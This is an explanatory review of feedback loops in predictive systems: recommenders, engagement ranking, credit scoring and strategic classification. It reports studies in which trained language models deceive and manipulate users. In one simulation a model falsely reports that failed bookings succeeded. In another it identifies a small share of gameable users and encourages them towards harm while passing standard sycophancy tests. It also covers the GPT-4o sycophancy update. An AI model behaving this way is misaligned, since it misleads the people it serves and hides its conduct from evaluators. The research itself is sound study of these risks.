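PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [ Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ)) ]
```

The first term is the new model's loss on the data that the old model produces. Lowering it is *learning*, which means finding patterns in that data. The part in brackets is the change in loss caused by people's response to the new model. Making it negative is *steering*, which means moving people towards behaviour that the model predicts well.

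Suppose half of a news site's visitors are partisans, whose next click the site predicts correctly 90% of the time, and half are casual readers, for whom it is right 60% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 75%. If the site finds better features and its accuracy on casual readers rises to 70%, overall accuracy rises to 80%. But if it fills the front page with inflammatory stories and half the casual readers stop visiting, partisans make up two thirds of the audience and overall accuracy also rises to 80%, even though the site predicts neither group better than before.

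Ordinary retraining only fits the model to existing data, so it never produced the extreme estimates that minimised the lender's loss. Whether a model trained for accuracy will steer people therefore depends on the training method as well as the objective.

### Hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines which training methods lead to steering. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. An incentive for it is *present* if causing the shift would improve performance. The incentive is *hidden* if the training method still wouldn't produce a model that causes the shift more often than chance, however much data and capacity the model had.

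In one very simple test, a model guesses two random numbers each round. Both average zero and the loss is the squared error, so the best guess is zero for both. But a guess above 0.5 for one number removes all the randomness from the other in the next round. This adds about 0.25 to the present loss and makes the next round easier. A second very simple test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. The program is set to maximise only its present reward, so it should never cooperate.

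Standard training methods passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many models side by side, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of models from the best 20%, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the models often gave up present performance to improve their future data. The researchers hadn't changed the loss or the reward. But the copying step compared models after their earlier behaviour had affected their scores, so it favoured models that had made their later tasks easier.

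Even without a selection step, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. A program that cooperates now usually cooperated on the previous move too, so Q-learning credited the current move with points that the previous one had earned.

The researchers also simulated a news recommender. Seeing an article made a user more interested in its topic, and users became more or less loyal to the site depending on how well the top article suited them. Population-based training, which selected for accuracy, produced accurate recommenders sooner than ordinary training did. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and the audience narrowed more quickly, usually to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. It caused more shift than ordinary training only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, and less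 shift below that level. The simulation assumes that recommendations change users, so it can't show that they change real readers. It does show that a team can increase how much a model steers users by changing how it tunes the model, even if the objective stays the same.

Something similar probably happens when a company tests several versions of a system on live users and launches the one with the best results. Each version's score comes from users it has already influenced, so the company can end up choosing a version because it steers users, even if it trained every version on fixed data. Scores from a short trial would reflect only influence that works quickly.

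### What engagement ranking selects

Social media companies rank posts mostly by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and time spent reading. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) audited Twitter's ranking in February 2023 to test how well this proxy matches what users say they want. The 806 participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. For comparison, the researchers took the ten most recent tweets from accounts each participant followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

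The table shows differences between engagement ranking and the chronological list in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers vary from tweet to tweet.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
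| Reader's feelings about their own political side | +0.08 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the platform with engagement ranking. But users in the audit wanted the political tweets it selected less than the ones they would have seen in chronological order. This is good evidence that the proxy differs from what users say they value, at least in a sample that was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

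The audit is weaker evidence of a loop, because it captured each user's timelines at only one point in time. Milli and colleagues suggest that a loop could form if people write angrier tweets because the ranking rewards them, or if users follow accounts that the ranking showed them. Either would also change the chronological list, so the comparison could understate the total effect. However, they also cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on users' political polarisation over periods of up to three months.

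### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, including some to memory, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI didn't determine how much each change contributed.

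Before release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI launched the model because users had responded positively, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions two days later, and began fully reverting to the previous version on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

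The live trial used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. User approval was therefore part of both the objective and the test, so a model that had become better at winning approval would do well on both. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so the episode shows at most one cycle of a feedback loop.

### Training on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated many rounds of a feedback loop in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, another language model supplied the users' ratings, and training made highly rated behaviour more likely.

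Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, a booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see, and they tended to give bad ratings if the model mentioned it. The model began to report that bookings had succeeded when they hadn't. In another setting, users wanted encouragement to take drugs, steal or act violently, and the model began to give it.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in these therapy-like conversations *gameable*, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The model identified these users from cues in their background and gave them that encouragement, while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from before training. Williams and colleagues admit that their simulated ratings don't represent real users in every setting, but the 2% result depends on only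 a small minority of users behaving this way.

There is some evidence that real users reward such answers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases of the most common type, distorted beliefs, made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*, which companies train to predict which answers people prefer and then use as a reward. Although this one was built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it didn't reliably discourage the risky ones.

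On average, people seem to prefer agreeable chatbot answers only weakly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta measured this preference in three datasets in which people had compared answers. In one, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the others were 8.6 and 1.5 points. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. It also depended on who was asked and how. When a user made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators for a dataset designed to study diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

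Training can amplify a weak preference for sycophantic answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimising a reward increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are more common among high-scoring answers than among all answers. Suppose 50% of a model's answers are sycophantic, but 60% of its top-scoring answers are. If training copies the top-scoring answers, the next version is sycophantic 60% of the time. If every round multiplies the odds of a sycophantic answer by the same factor, 1.5, the share reaches 88% after five rounds.

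*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence against blaming the objective for sycophancy. It reports sycophancy scores on three benchmarks at each training stage of three open models. After instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, each model's score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One of the largest increases came in a later stage that rewards answers a computer can check.

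This makes it doubtful that human approval is the main source of sycophancy. It is less informative about feedback loops, because the three models learned from fixed datasets and nobody retrained them on ratings from their own users. Example answers can also feed model output back into training, since OpenAI states that it fine-tunes on responses written by "humans or existing models".

### Changing the objective

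One remedy is to replace clicks or ratings with a better proxy, such as what people say they want. Milli and colleagues tried this by re-ranking roughly twenty tweets for each user by whether the user said they wanted to see more like them. The new lists contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than lists ranked by engagement. But nearly all the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from showing fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Many tweets tied in the ranking, and breaking ties against hostile tweets mostly avoided this one-sidedness. Platforms also have far fewer survey answers than clicks, and platforms that sell advertising have a reason to prefer whatever keeps people online.

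Another option is a longer-term target, which would count harms that appear after the user has rated an answer. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, and *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026), a position paper, makes a similar case. But a longer-term target also gives a system more incentive to change people. Krueger and colleagues note that a learner which counts only its present reward has no incentive to shift its future data, because any benefit arrives too late. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as training over long horizons improves, although their trials with up to ten steps were too unstable to show it.

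*Path-specific objectives* are meant to remove that incentive directly. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) illustrates the idea with a person standing on a short path beside a river. A program can take a long path for a small reward, or push the person into the river and take the short path. An ordinary program pushes the person. Under a path-specific objective, the program values each action as if the person would stay on the path whatever it did, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river anyway, the program still responds by taking the short path.

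For a recommender, the protected quantity would be users' preferences. The system would adapt to them but not be rewarded for changing them. Designers would need to define which changes count as changes in preference and model what people would have preferred without the recommendations. Williams and colleagues doubt that such methods are enough without unrealistic assumptions. Krueger and colleagues tried a simpler technique, *context swapping*, which moves models between separate groups of users so that none benefits from having changed its own group. It worked well in their simple tests but failed in the recommender simulation.

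A system with no incentive to change people's preferences may still change them by accident. A team could add a penalty for any change, but that would give the system an incentive to keep those preferences fixed. Krueger and colleagues think this is often worse, because people should be able to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

Penalties for sycophancy have a similar problem. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) found in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* that, on a dataset of moral-advice questions, answers that scored higher for social sycophancy were also more *receptive*, a quality that helps people talk across disagreements. Penalizing those scores could make a chatbot worse at disagreeing with people constructively. Systems can also learn to get around a penalty. When Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training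 data, the trained model in the booking setting stopped giving false confirmations but began to talk users out of their trips.

The most direct approach is to train for the improvement a team wants. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions should design and judge predictive systems by their effect on outcomes. Suppose tutoring would cut one student's risk of dropping out from 80% to 78%, and another's from 50% to 30%. A school that ranks students by risk would tutor the first student, although the second would benefit ten times as much.

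To train such a model, the school needs to know how similar students do with and without tutoring. Past records may not show this, especially if students with the same record always got the same score and the same treatment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that some randomness in the predictions can make the effects identifiable. The staff also have to use the system. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which caseworkers largely ignored a tool for choosing the most effective programme for each jobseeker. An outcome can also be a proxy, since a school could raise its graduation rate by making exams easier.

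### When steering is the purpose

Many systems are built to change what they predict. A school predicts which students will drop out so that it can help them stay, and a collision alarm predicts a crash so that the driver can avoid it. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. Removing every performative effect from such a programme, meaning every way its predictions change the outcome, would also remove its benefit.

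*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes two positions distinguished by the philosopher Khosrowi. On the *appraisal* view, a performative effect can be good. On the *mitigation* view, modellers should anticipate how people will respond and counteract the effect. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because appraisal may let modellers' values shape a prediction until nobody has reason to believe it, and mitigation may lose real benefits. This dilemma largely doesn't arise for a collision alarm, because almost everyone on the road wants fewer crashes, but it does for a news recommender, whose users have not agreed on what they should become interested in.

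In practice, whoever controls the system usually chooses the direction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review a measure of this control called *performative power*, which is the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause by choosing among a given set of actions. A firm with no performative power can learn from the data but cannot change it. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most power, and personalised predictions increase it. If two firms offer perfectly interchangeable services, neither has any power because users can leave, but few real platforms are that easy to replace.

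Users can sometimes steer too, by coordinating the data they supply. In one model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present, a group adds a rare signal to its data, such as a hidden watermark in videos, and pairs the signal with the label it wants the system to learn. If 1% of users do this and the signal would otherwise appear in one case in 100,000, the system gives the desired label to at least 99.9% of cases carrying the signal. This result assumes that the firm fits its data perfectly and takes no countermeasures.

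Sharma and colleagues argue that people have to discover their own values, and that an assistant risks disempowering users if it substitutes its judgment for theirs, even when the aim is to help them. An objective such as "long-term well-being" still requires someone to define well-being, and currently that is usually the company that trains the model.

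## How can the choice of input features create a feedback loop?

A model with a sensible objective can still create a feedback loop through its inputs if its decisions change a feature that the system will read again. Pagan and colleagues call this a feature loop if only the record changes. The risk depends on what can change the feature. Some features record the system's own decisions, such as past police patrols, earlier loan refusals and an item's position on a web page. People can change other features once those features affect decisions, for example by opening several credit lines. Neither the system nor people can easily change a date of birth or the floor area of a house.

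### From a decision back to the input

Suppose a lender refuses anyone who scores below 600, and takes 15 points off for each refusal in the past year. It refuses an applicant with 595 points, which lowers the score to 580. The applicant then gets a pay rise, which adds 10 points. Without the refusal, the score would now be 605 and the lender would approve the loan. Instead it is 590, so the lender refuses again and the score drops to 575, even though the applicant has done nothing to lower it.

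People's reactions can also change a feature. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might count books when it selects pupils. Parents who learn this can buy books that nobody reads. The next year's applications then list more books, and the count becomes less informative about the children. If the school retrains its model on those records, the model gives books less weight, parents stop buying them, and the count may become informative again.

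A model's price predictions don't change a house's size, number of bedrooms or location. Google's developer lesson *Production ML systems* therefore considers a feedback loop unlikely in a model that predicts prices from these features. However, the predictions can still influence sale prices, which then become training data, as happened on Khritankov's simulated housing website. When a model judges people, using only features they can't change also has a drawback. If a lender used only age and birthplace, applicants would have no way to earn a better decision.

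With some features, it is harder to tell whether the model's output will affect them. Google gives the example of a university ranking that rewards selectivity. If a university with 2,000 places gets 10,000 applications, it admits 20% of applicants. A high rank might attract 2,500 more applications, which would cut the rate to 16% and raise the rank further. As with the traffic forecast, this loop involves no deliberate manipulation, so a team that looked only for that would miss it.

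### Strategic classification

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, treat deliberate changes as a game between two players. "Jury" publishes a classifier, which is a rule that accepts or rejects people. "Contestant" represents the people whom the rule judges. They see the rule and can change their features at a cost. A person with features x chooses the features y that maximise

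```
f(y) − c(x, y)
```

where f is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and c is the cost of changing x to y. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a person whom the rule would reject changes features only if there is a way to get accepted that costs less than 2. Jury tries to classify people correctly by their original features. The model therefore treats every change as gaming, even if it makes the person better qualified.

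Because Jury moves first, it can choose a rule that allows for people's response. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) has an example in which everyone with a score of at least 50 is qualified. Suppose people can raise their scores by two points but not by three. If the published bar is 50, unqualified people with 48 or 49 points will also reach it. A bar of 52 keeps them out, but qualified people with 50 or 51 points then have to raise their scores to get a result they already deserved. If they all do, every decision is correct, but the rule wrongly rejects any qualified person who can't.

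People change their answers when the answers have consequences. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites an experiment in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, so as to look poorer. It was much easier for those households to change the record by misreporting than by selling their televisions.

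Finding the best rule can be difficult even when Jury knows all the costs. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for *separable* costs, where the cost of a change is the value of the new features minus the value of the old ones, as with the price of extra books. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm can do it quickly for every large problem. They tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using assumed costs for the spammers. It beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were inaccurate.

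Retraining a model after people react to it can work much worse than anticipating their reactions. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) simulates people who can change three behaviours, with half the people finding this ten times as easy as the rest. An ordinary regression had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data but 4,198 once people responded to it. Retraining on the new behaviour reduced the error to 1,491, the next retraining raised it to 4,215, and the rule had still not settled after 1,000 rounds. A rule that anticipated people's responses had an error of 6.86 on its first use. Retraining on all past data eventually reduced the error to 7.19, according to the paper's online appendix (2026). The simulation used settings chosen to make manipulation matter a lot, so these numbers don't indicate how bad the problem usually is.

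Many companies try to prevent gaming by keeping their rules secret. Most of the theory assumes that people know the rule exactly, though *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies people who have to estimate it from what they can observe. Secrecy can fail suddenly. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a fraudster who spent several months using 30 SIM cards to work out a digital lender's algorithm, then took $30,000 in one day.

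### Features that cause the outcome

Buying books and storing them in the attic doesn't improve a child's schoolwork, but some changes people make to get a better decision do improve the outcome. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) calls a response *gaming* if it changes only the prediction, and *improvement* if it also changes the outcome for the better. The paper measures the improvement from a rule as the average outcome after people respond to it minus the average outcome before.

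The main example is a company that filters job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source software. If contributing makes people better engineers, it is a *causal* feature, and applicants who contribute more to get the job also become more skilled. If skilled engineers simply contribute more, it is a non-causal feature, and extra contributions only make an applicant look better. The company's past records could show the same correlation between contributions and skill in both cases.

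A feature may be only partly causal. Suppose engineers with ten more contributions score 8 points higher on a skills test. Three of those points come from the practice they get by contributing, and the other five exist because better engineers contribute more. An applicant who adds ten contributions to get hired gains 3 points, but a model trained on the old records predicts a gain of 8. So a model that uses only causal features can still become inaccurate when people respond to it.

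A non-causal feature can also lead to improvement. A coding test result doesn't make anyone a better engineer, but if practice is the easiest way to raise the result, applicants will practise. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example of this and conclude that a team has to understand both what causes the outcome and how hard each feature is to change. They also prove that designing rules that reliably lead to improvement is as hard as discovering which variables cause which. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) uses people's responses to identify causal features. If applicants raise a feature and their outcomes improve, the feature is probably causal.

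A team can sometimes encourage the right kind of effort by changing the weights on the input features. Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse this in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018). Suppose an hour of study adds 3 marks to a student's exam and 2 to the homework, while an hour of copying adds 4 marks to the homework and none to the exam. If the exam has weight w in the final grade and homework has the rest, an hour of study adds 2 + w to the grade and an hour of copying adds 4 − 4w. Studying raises the grade more when w is above 0.4, so the teacher can still count homework, as long as it makes up less than 60% of the grade. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any grading rule that never penalises higher marks can produce the effort a teacher wants, a weighted sum can too. Their proof assumes one student, or a group of identical students, who always spend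 their time in the way that raises their grade most. In a real class, copying is easier for some students than for others, so one set of weights may not work for everyone.

Using only causal features doesn't prevent performative effects. If contributing to open-source software improves skill, a hiring rule that rewards contributions makes applicants more skilled, which the company would welcome. The decision can also affect the outcome directly. Even a lender that used only causal features could cause a default by charging too much interest.

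A loop can be harmful even when every feature is causal and every prediction is correct. Suppose a courier asks for a loan to replace a broken van, and the lender refuses because the courier's income is low. Without the van, the courier earns less and really is less likely to repay the next loan, so the lender refuses again, with more reason than before. Using causal features protects the lender against applicants who only improve their records, but it doesn't stop the lender's decisions from making applicants' circumstances worse.

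### The Kenya experiment

Björkegren and colleagues ran a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi to test a rule designed to withstand gaming. They imitated lenders that analyse applicants' phone use to decide who gets a small loan. Financial regulations prevented them from making real loans, so they paid participants according to a model's predictions about them. Participants installed an app called Smart Sensing, which recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as how many calls they made and when they sent texts.

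In the first stage, the researchers measured how easily people could change each behaviour. In some weeks, participants received a flat payment whatever they did. In others, the app offered a random amount for one behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for every text sent after 6 p.m. or 12 shillings for every incoming call. The researchers assumed that each additional text or call is harder than the one before, and estimated how quickly the difficulty rises. Dividing the payment by this estimate gives the expected change in behaviour.

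| Behaviour | Estimated manipulation cost | Expected weekly increase at 1 cent per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| People who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Average length of evening calls, in seconds | 19,761 | almost none |

People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. It was about twice as easy for someone at the 90th percentile as for someone at the 10th. This variation matters more than the average change, because if everyone sent exactly 29 extra texts, the model could subtract 29.

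In the second stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that a participant was, for example, a high earner or intelligent. The ordinary rule came from LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak features. The manipulation-robust rule came from a method that used the estimated costs to predict how people would respond and chose the weights that would be most accurate after they had responded. Each rule used at most three features. For income, the ordinary rule deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, while the robust rule deducted 0.107 cents, plus 0.121 cents for each text sent or received in the evening. For each outgoing call, the ordinary rule added 0.625 cents and the robust rule added 0.542 cents.

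Some participants learned only which characteristic the app was trying to guess. Others also saw the formula and had a calculator that showed how their behaviour would affect the payment. The table gives the typical difference (the root mean squared error), in dollars, between what people were paid and what they should have been paid based on their real characteristics, combined across all the characteristics the app tried to guess.

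| Situation | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks with no incentive to change | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Formula secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Formula disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |
| Forecast for a disclosed formula | 7.78 | 4.02 |

When the formula was disclosed, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the ordinary rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). In weeks without incentives, its error was 2% higher. Disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%. The researchers report a 9.3% increase in error from disclosure with the robust rule, but this compares the disclosed robust rule with the secret ordinary rule. Compared with the secret robust rule, the increase is 11%.

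The forecast was almost right for the robust rule but far too pessimistic for the ordinary one, because people gamed the ordinary rule much less than the model predicted. The researchers suggest that their method works mainly by avoiding rules that are easy to game, and that it may not need precise estimates of how hard each input is to manipulate. For income alone, the robust rule had a lower error when the rules were disclosed (3.48 against 3.68), but the comparison used only 74 and 90 weekly observations, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.495).

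This is strong evidence that a team can measure manipulation costs and use them to build a better rule. It doesn't show how much such a rule would help a lender. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, and sending fewer texts doesn't raise anyone's income, so all the changes were gaming. The researchers also didn't retrain a rule on the behaviour it had produced. When they simulated this with their estimated costs, the retrained rule performed almost as well as the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. The rule for predicting intelligence eventually did worse than if they had never retrained it.

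Few teams could run such an experiment before choosing their features. As a cheaper alternative, Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including 13 experts, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, the researchers predict that a disclosed income rule built on the guesses would have an error of 3.64, compared with 3.59 using the measured costs and 3.88 for the ordinary rule. Using the guesses did not improve the rule for intelligence.

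### Feature audits and remedies

An audit can extend the record suggested earlier for NarxCare's count of pharmacies. Besides how decisions might change a feature, the record should state which process writes the feature, how long a value stays in the data and who could change it on purpose. Keeping this record doesn't reduce accuracy. Google separately advises teams to monitor features and remove those that contribute little. Removing them has little effect on accuracy and leaves fewer features to audit.

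**Position on a page.** Suppose a news site shows article A above article B, and only half its readers look at B. Of the readers who see each article, 10% click A and 12% click B. The site records click rates of 10% and 6%, so a model trained on those rates keeps A at the top. If position is also an input during training, the model can learn that second place halves the clicks. When the site ranks new pages, it sets that input to first place for every article. The model then predicts 10% for A and 12% for B, so B moves up.

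Holding position constant makes the predicted click rates less accurate, since A will get only 5% in second place. This doesn't affect the order, but a site that charges advertisers by expected clicks would have to restore the real positions after ranking. The method also needs articles that have appeared in different places. If A was always first and B always second, the model can't separate the effect of position from that of appeal. The site could fix this by reversing the order on a random 5% of visits. If the usual order gets 17 clicks per 100 visits and the reverse gets 16, the site would lose one click in every 2,000 visits.

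Designers can limit feedback by using feature values from before the system acted. A hospital could use test results from before the first alert, and a bookshop could count only sales that didn't come from its own recommendations. Values become less useful as they age, however. Suppose a feature explains 20% of the variation in an outcome, and its correlation with its value a year earlier is 0.9. If the old value matters only because it predicts the current one, a one-year-old value explains about 16% of the variation and a three-year-old value about 11%. New customers may have no earlier values at all. Older records can also reflect earlier decisions. Arrest records, for example, depend on where police chose to patrol, which affected the records long before police used software.

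A team can remove features that are easy to manipulate, or give them less weight. Björkegren and colleagues compared these options using their model of participants' behaviour. The errors below are predicted values, in dollars.

| Rule | Income, secret | Income, disclosed | Intelligence, secret | Intelligence, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all features | 3.572 | 3.876 | 4.972 | 4.988 |
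| Ordinary, cheapest half dropped | 3.602 | 3.602 | 4.991 | 4.991 |
| Ordinary, cheapest three quarters dropped | 3.615 | 3.615 | 4.999 | 4.999 |
| Robust | 3.584 | 3.591 | 4.973 | 4.975 |

When predicting income, dropping the half of the features that are easiest to manipulate raises the error by 0.8% if the rule stays secret and cuts it by 7% if people know the rule. When predicting intelligence, dropping them is slightly worse than keeping them, even if people know the rule. The robust rule does best in both cases when people know the rule, but its advantage over dropping features is under half a percent. A team without good estimates of how easily each feature can be manipulated could reasonably choose to drop the ones that are obviously easy to manipulate.

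The main objection to dropping a feature is that correlated features may take its place. Suppose a lender removes past refusals but keeps the number of recent loan applications. A refused applicant usually applies elsewhere, which raises that number. If the two features are on the same scale with a correlation of 0.8, and only refusals had any weight before, ordinary retraining gives applications 80% of the old weight, so most of the feedback loop remains.

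A correlated feature continues the loop only if the decision changes it as well. Age may be correlated with refusals and take over some of their weight, but a refusal doesn't change a person's age. In Kenya, paying people for missed incoming calls also increased the number of texts they sent, perhaps because they were asking friends to ring. Such links may be uncommon, since Björkegren and colleagues found statistically significant effects on other behaviours in only 5.4% of cases, about what chance would produce. A team can check for substitutes by estimating how one typical decision would change all the remaining features together, and how much those changes would move the score. If it can't estimate this from records, it could add a little random noise to live predictions and check whether the noise affects later inputs.

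## How can the decision threshold create a feedback loop?

A score has little effect until someone acts on it, often by applying a cutoff. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a credit score of at least 600. The cutoff determines who gets a loan, and repaying or defaulting on that loan changes the borrower's next score. It also determines which outcomes the lender can learn from, because a refused applicant has no loan to repay. And it gives people with a score of 590 a reason to raise it by ten points. Moving the cutoff to 620 changes all three effects, even if the model, its objective and its features stay the same.

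### How a loan changes the next score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model how lending decisions change the credit scores of whole groups. In their simulations, repaying a loan adds 75 points to the borrower's score and defaulting removes 150. If p is the chance of repayment, the expected change from getting a loan is

```
75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150
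```

An applicant's expected change in score is positive only when p, the probability of repayment, is above two thirds. If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a repayment, its expected profit is proportional to p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4, which is positive only when p is above 0.8. Applicants with a probability between two thirds and 0.8 would therefore gain points on average from loans on which the bank would expect to lose money.

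Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes for a group: improvement (the average score rises), stagnation (it stays the same) and active harm (it falls). The bank lends to the safest applicants first, and the outcome depends on how far down the list it goes. For example, a minority group of 100 people might include 20 with a 90% chance of repaying, 20 with a 70% chance, 20 with a 60% chance and 40 with a 40% chance.

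| Share of the group that gets loans | Lowest repayment chance accepted | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 |
| 40% | 70% | +12 |
| 60% | 60% | +9 |
| 75% | 40% | 0 |
| 85% | 40% | −6 |

A bank that only wants profit approves 20% of minority applicants, and the minority's average score rises by 10.5 points. A regulator might instead require equal approval rates for the minority and the majority, a criterion known as *demographic parity*. The majority makes up 82% of applicants, and 85% of its members have a 95% chance of repaying, while the rest have a 50% chance. The bank could comply by refusing good majority applicants or by accepting poor minority ones, and the second option costs less because the majority is so much larger. The bank therefore approves 85% of both groups. The minority gets more loans, but many go to people who will probably default,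 so the group's average score falls by 6 points.

Equal approval rates can also help the minority. If the two groups were the same size, the bank would approve 40% of each, which is the best rate in the table for the minority. If a default cost the bank ten times what a repayment earned, the bank would require a repayment chance of about 91% and, without equal rates, would lend to nobody in the minority. With equal rates, it would approve 20% of each group. The minority would gain 10.5 points on average, but the majority's approval rate would drop from 85% to 20%.

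Liu and colleagues ran their model on a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with a population that was 18% black and 82% white. Equal approval rates lowered the black group's expected average score when a default cost four times what a repayment earned, but not when it cost ten times. Another criterion, *equal opportunity*, requires the bank to approve the same share of the people in each group who would repay, and it didn't lower that score in either case. But Liu and colleagues prove that both criteria can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline, so a team can't tell which is safe without knowing the details of its case. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) also identifies cases in which fairness constraints leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

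The scores and repayment rates in this study are real, but the 75-point gain, the 150-point loss and the rule that a refusal leaves the score unchanged are assumptions. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) points out that refused applicants may apply elsewhere, and that each credit check can lower their score. If a refusal cost 10 points in the example above, lending to 20% of the minority would raise the group's average by only 2.5 points. Lending to nobody in the group would lower its average by 10 points, whereas in the original model the average would stagnate. Liu and colleagues consider the effect of a refused application small compared with that of a default, but refusals can be much more common than defaults.

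The model also covers only one round of lending. If the bank applies a fixed cutoff repeatedly, an early default can have a lasting effect. Suppose two applicants each have 610 points and the same chance of repaying, and the cutoff is 600. One repays and rises to 685, and the other defaults and falls to 460. In the model only a loan can change a score, so the second applicant can never get back above 600. Real applicants can also raise their scores in other ways, such as by paying off existing debts, but the cutoff still takes away one of the main ways to recover.

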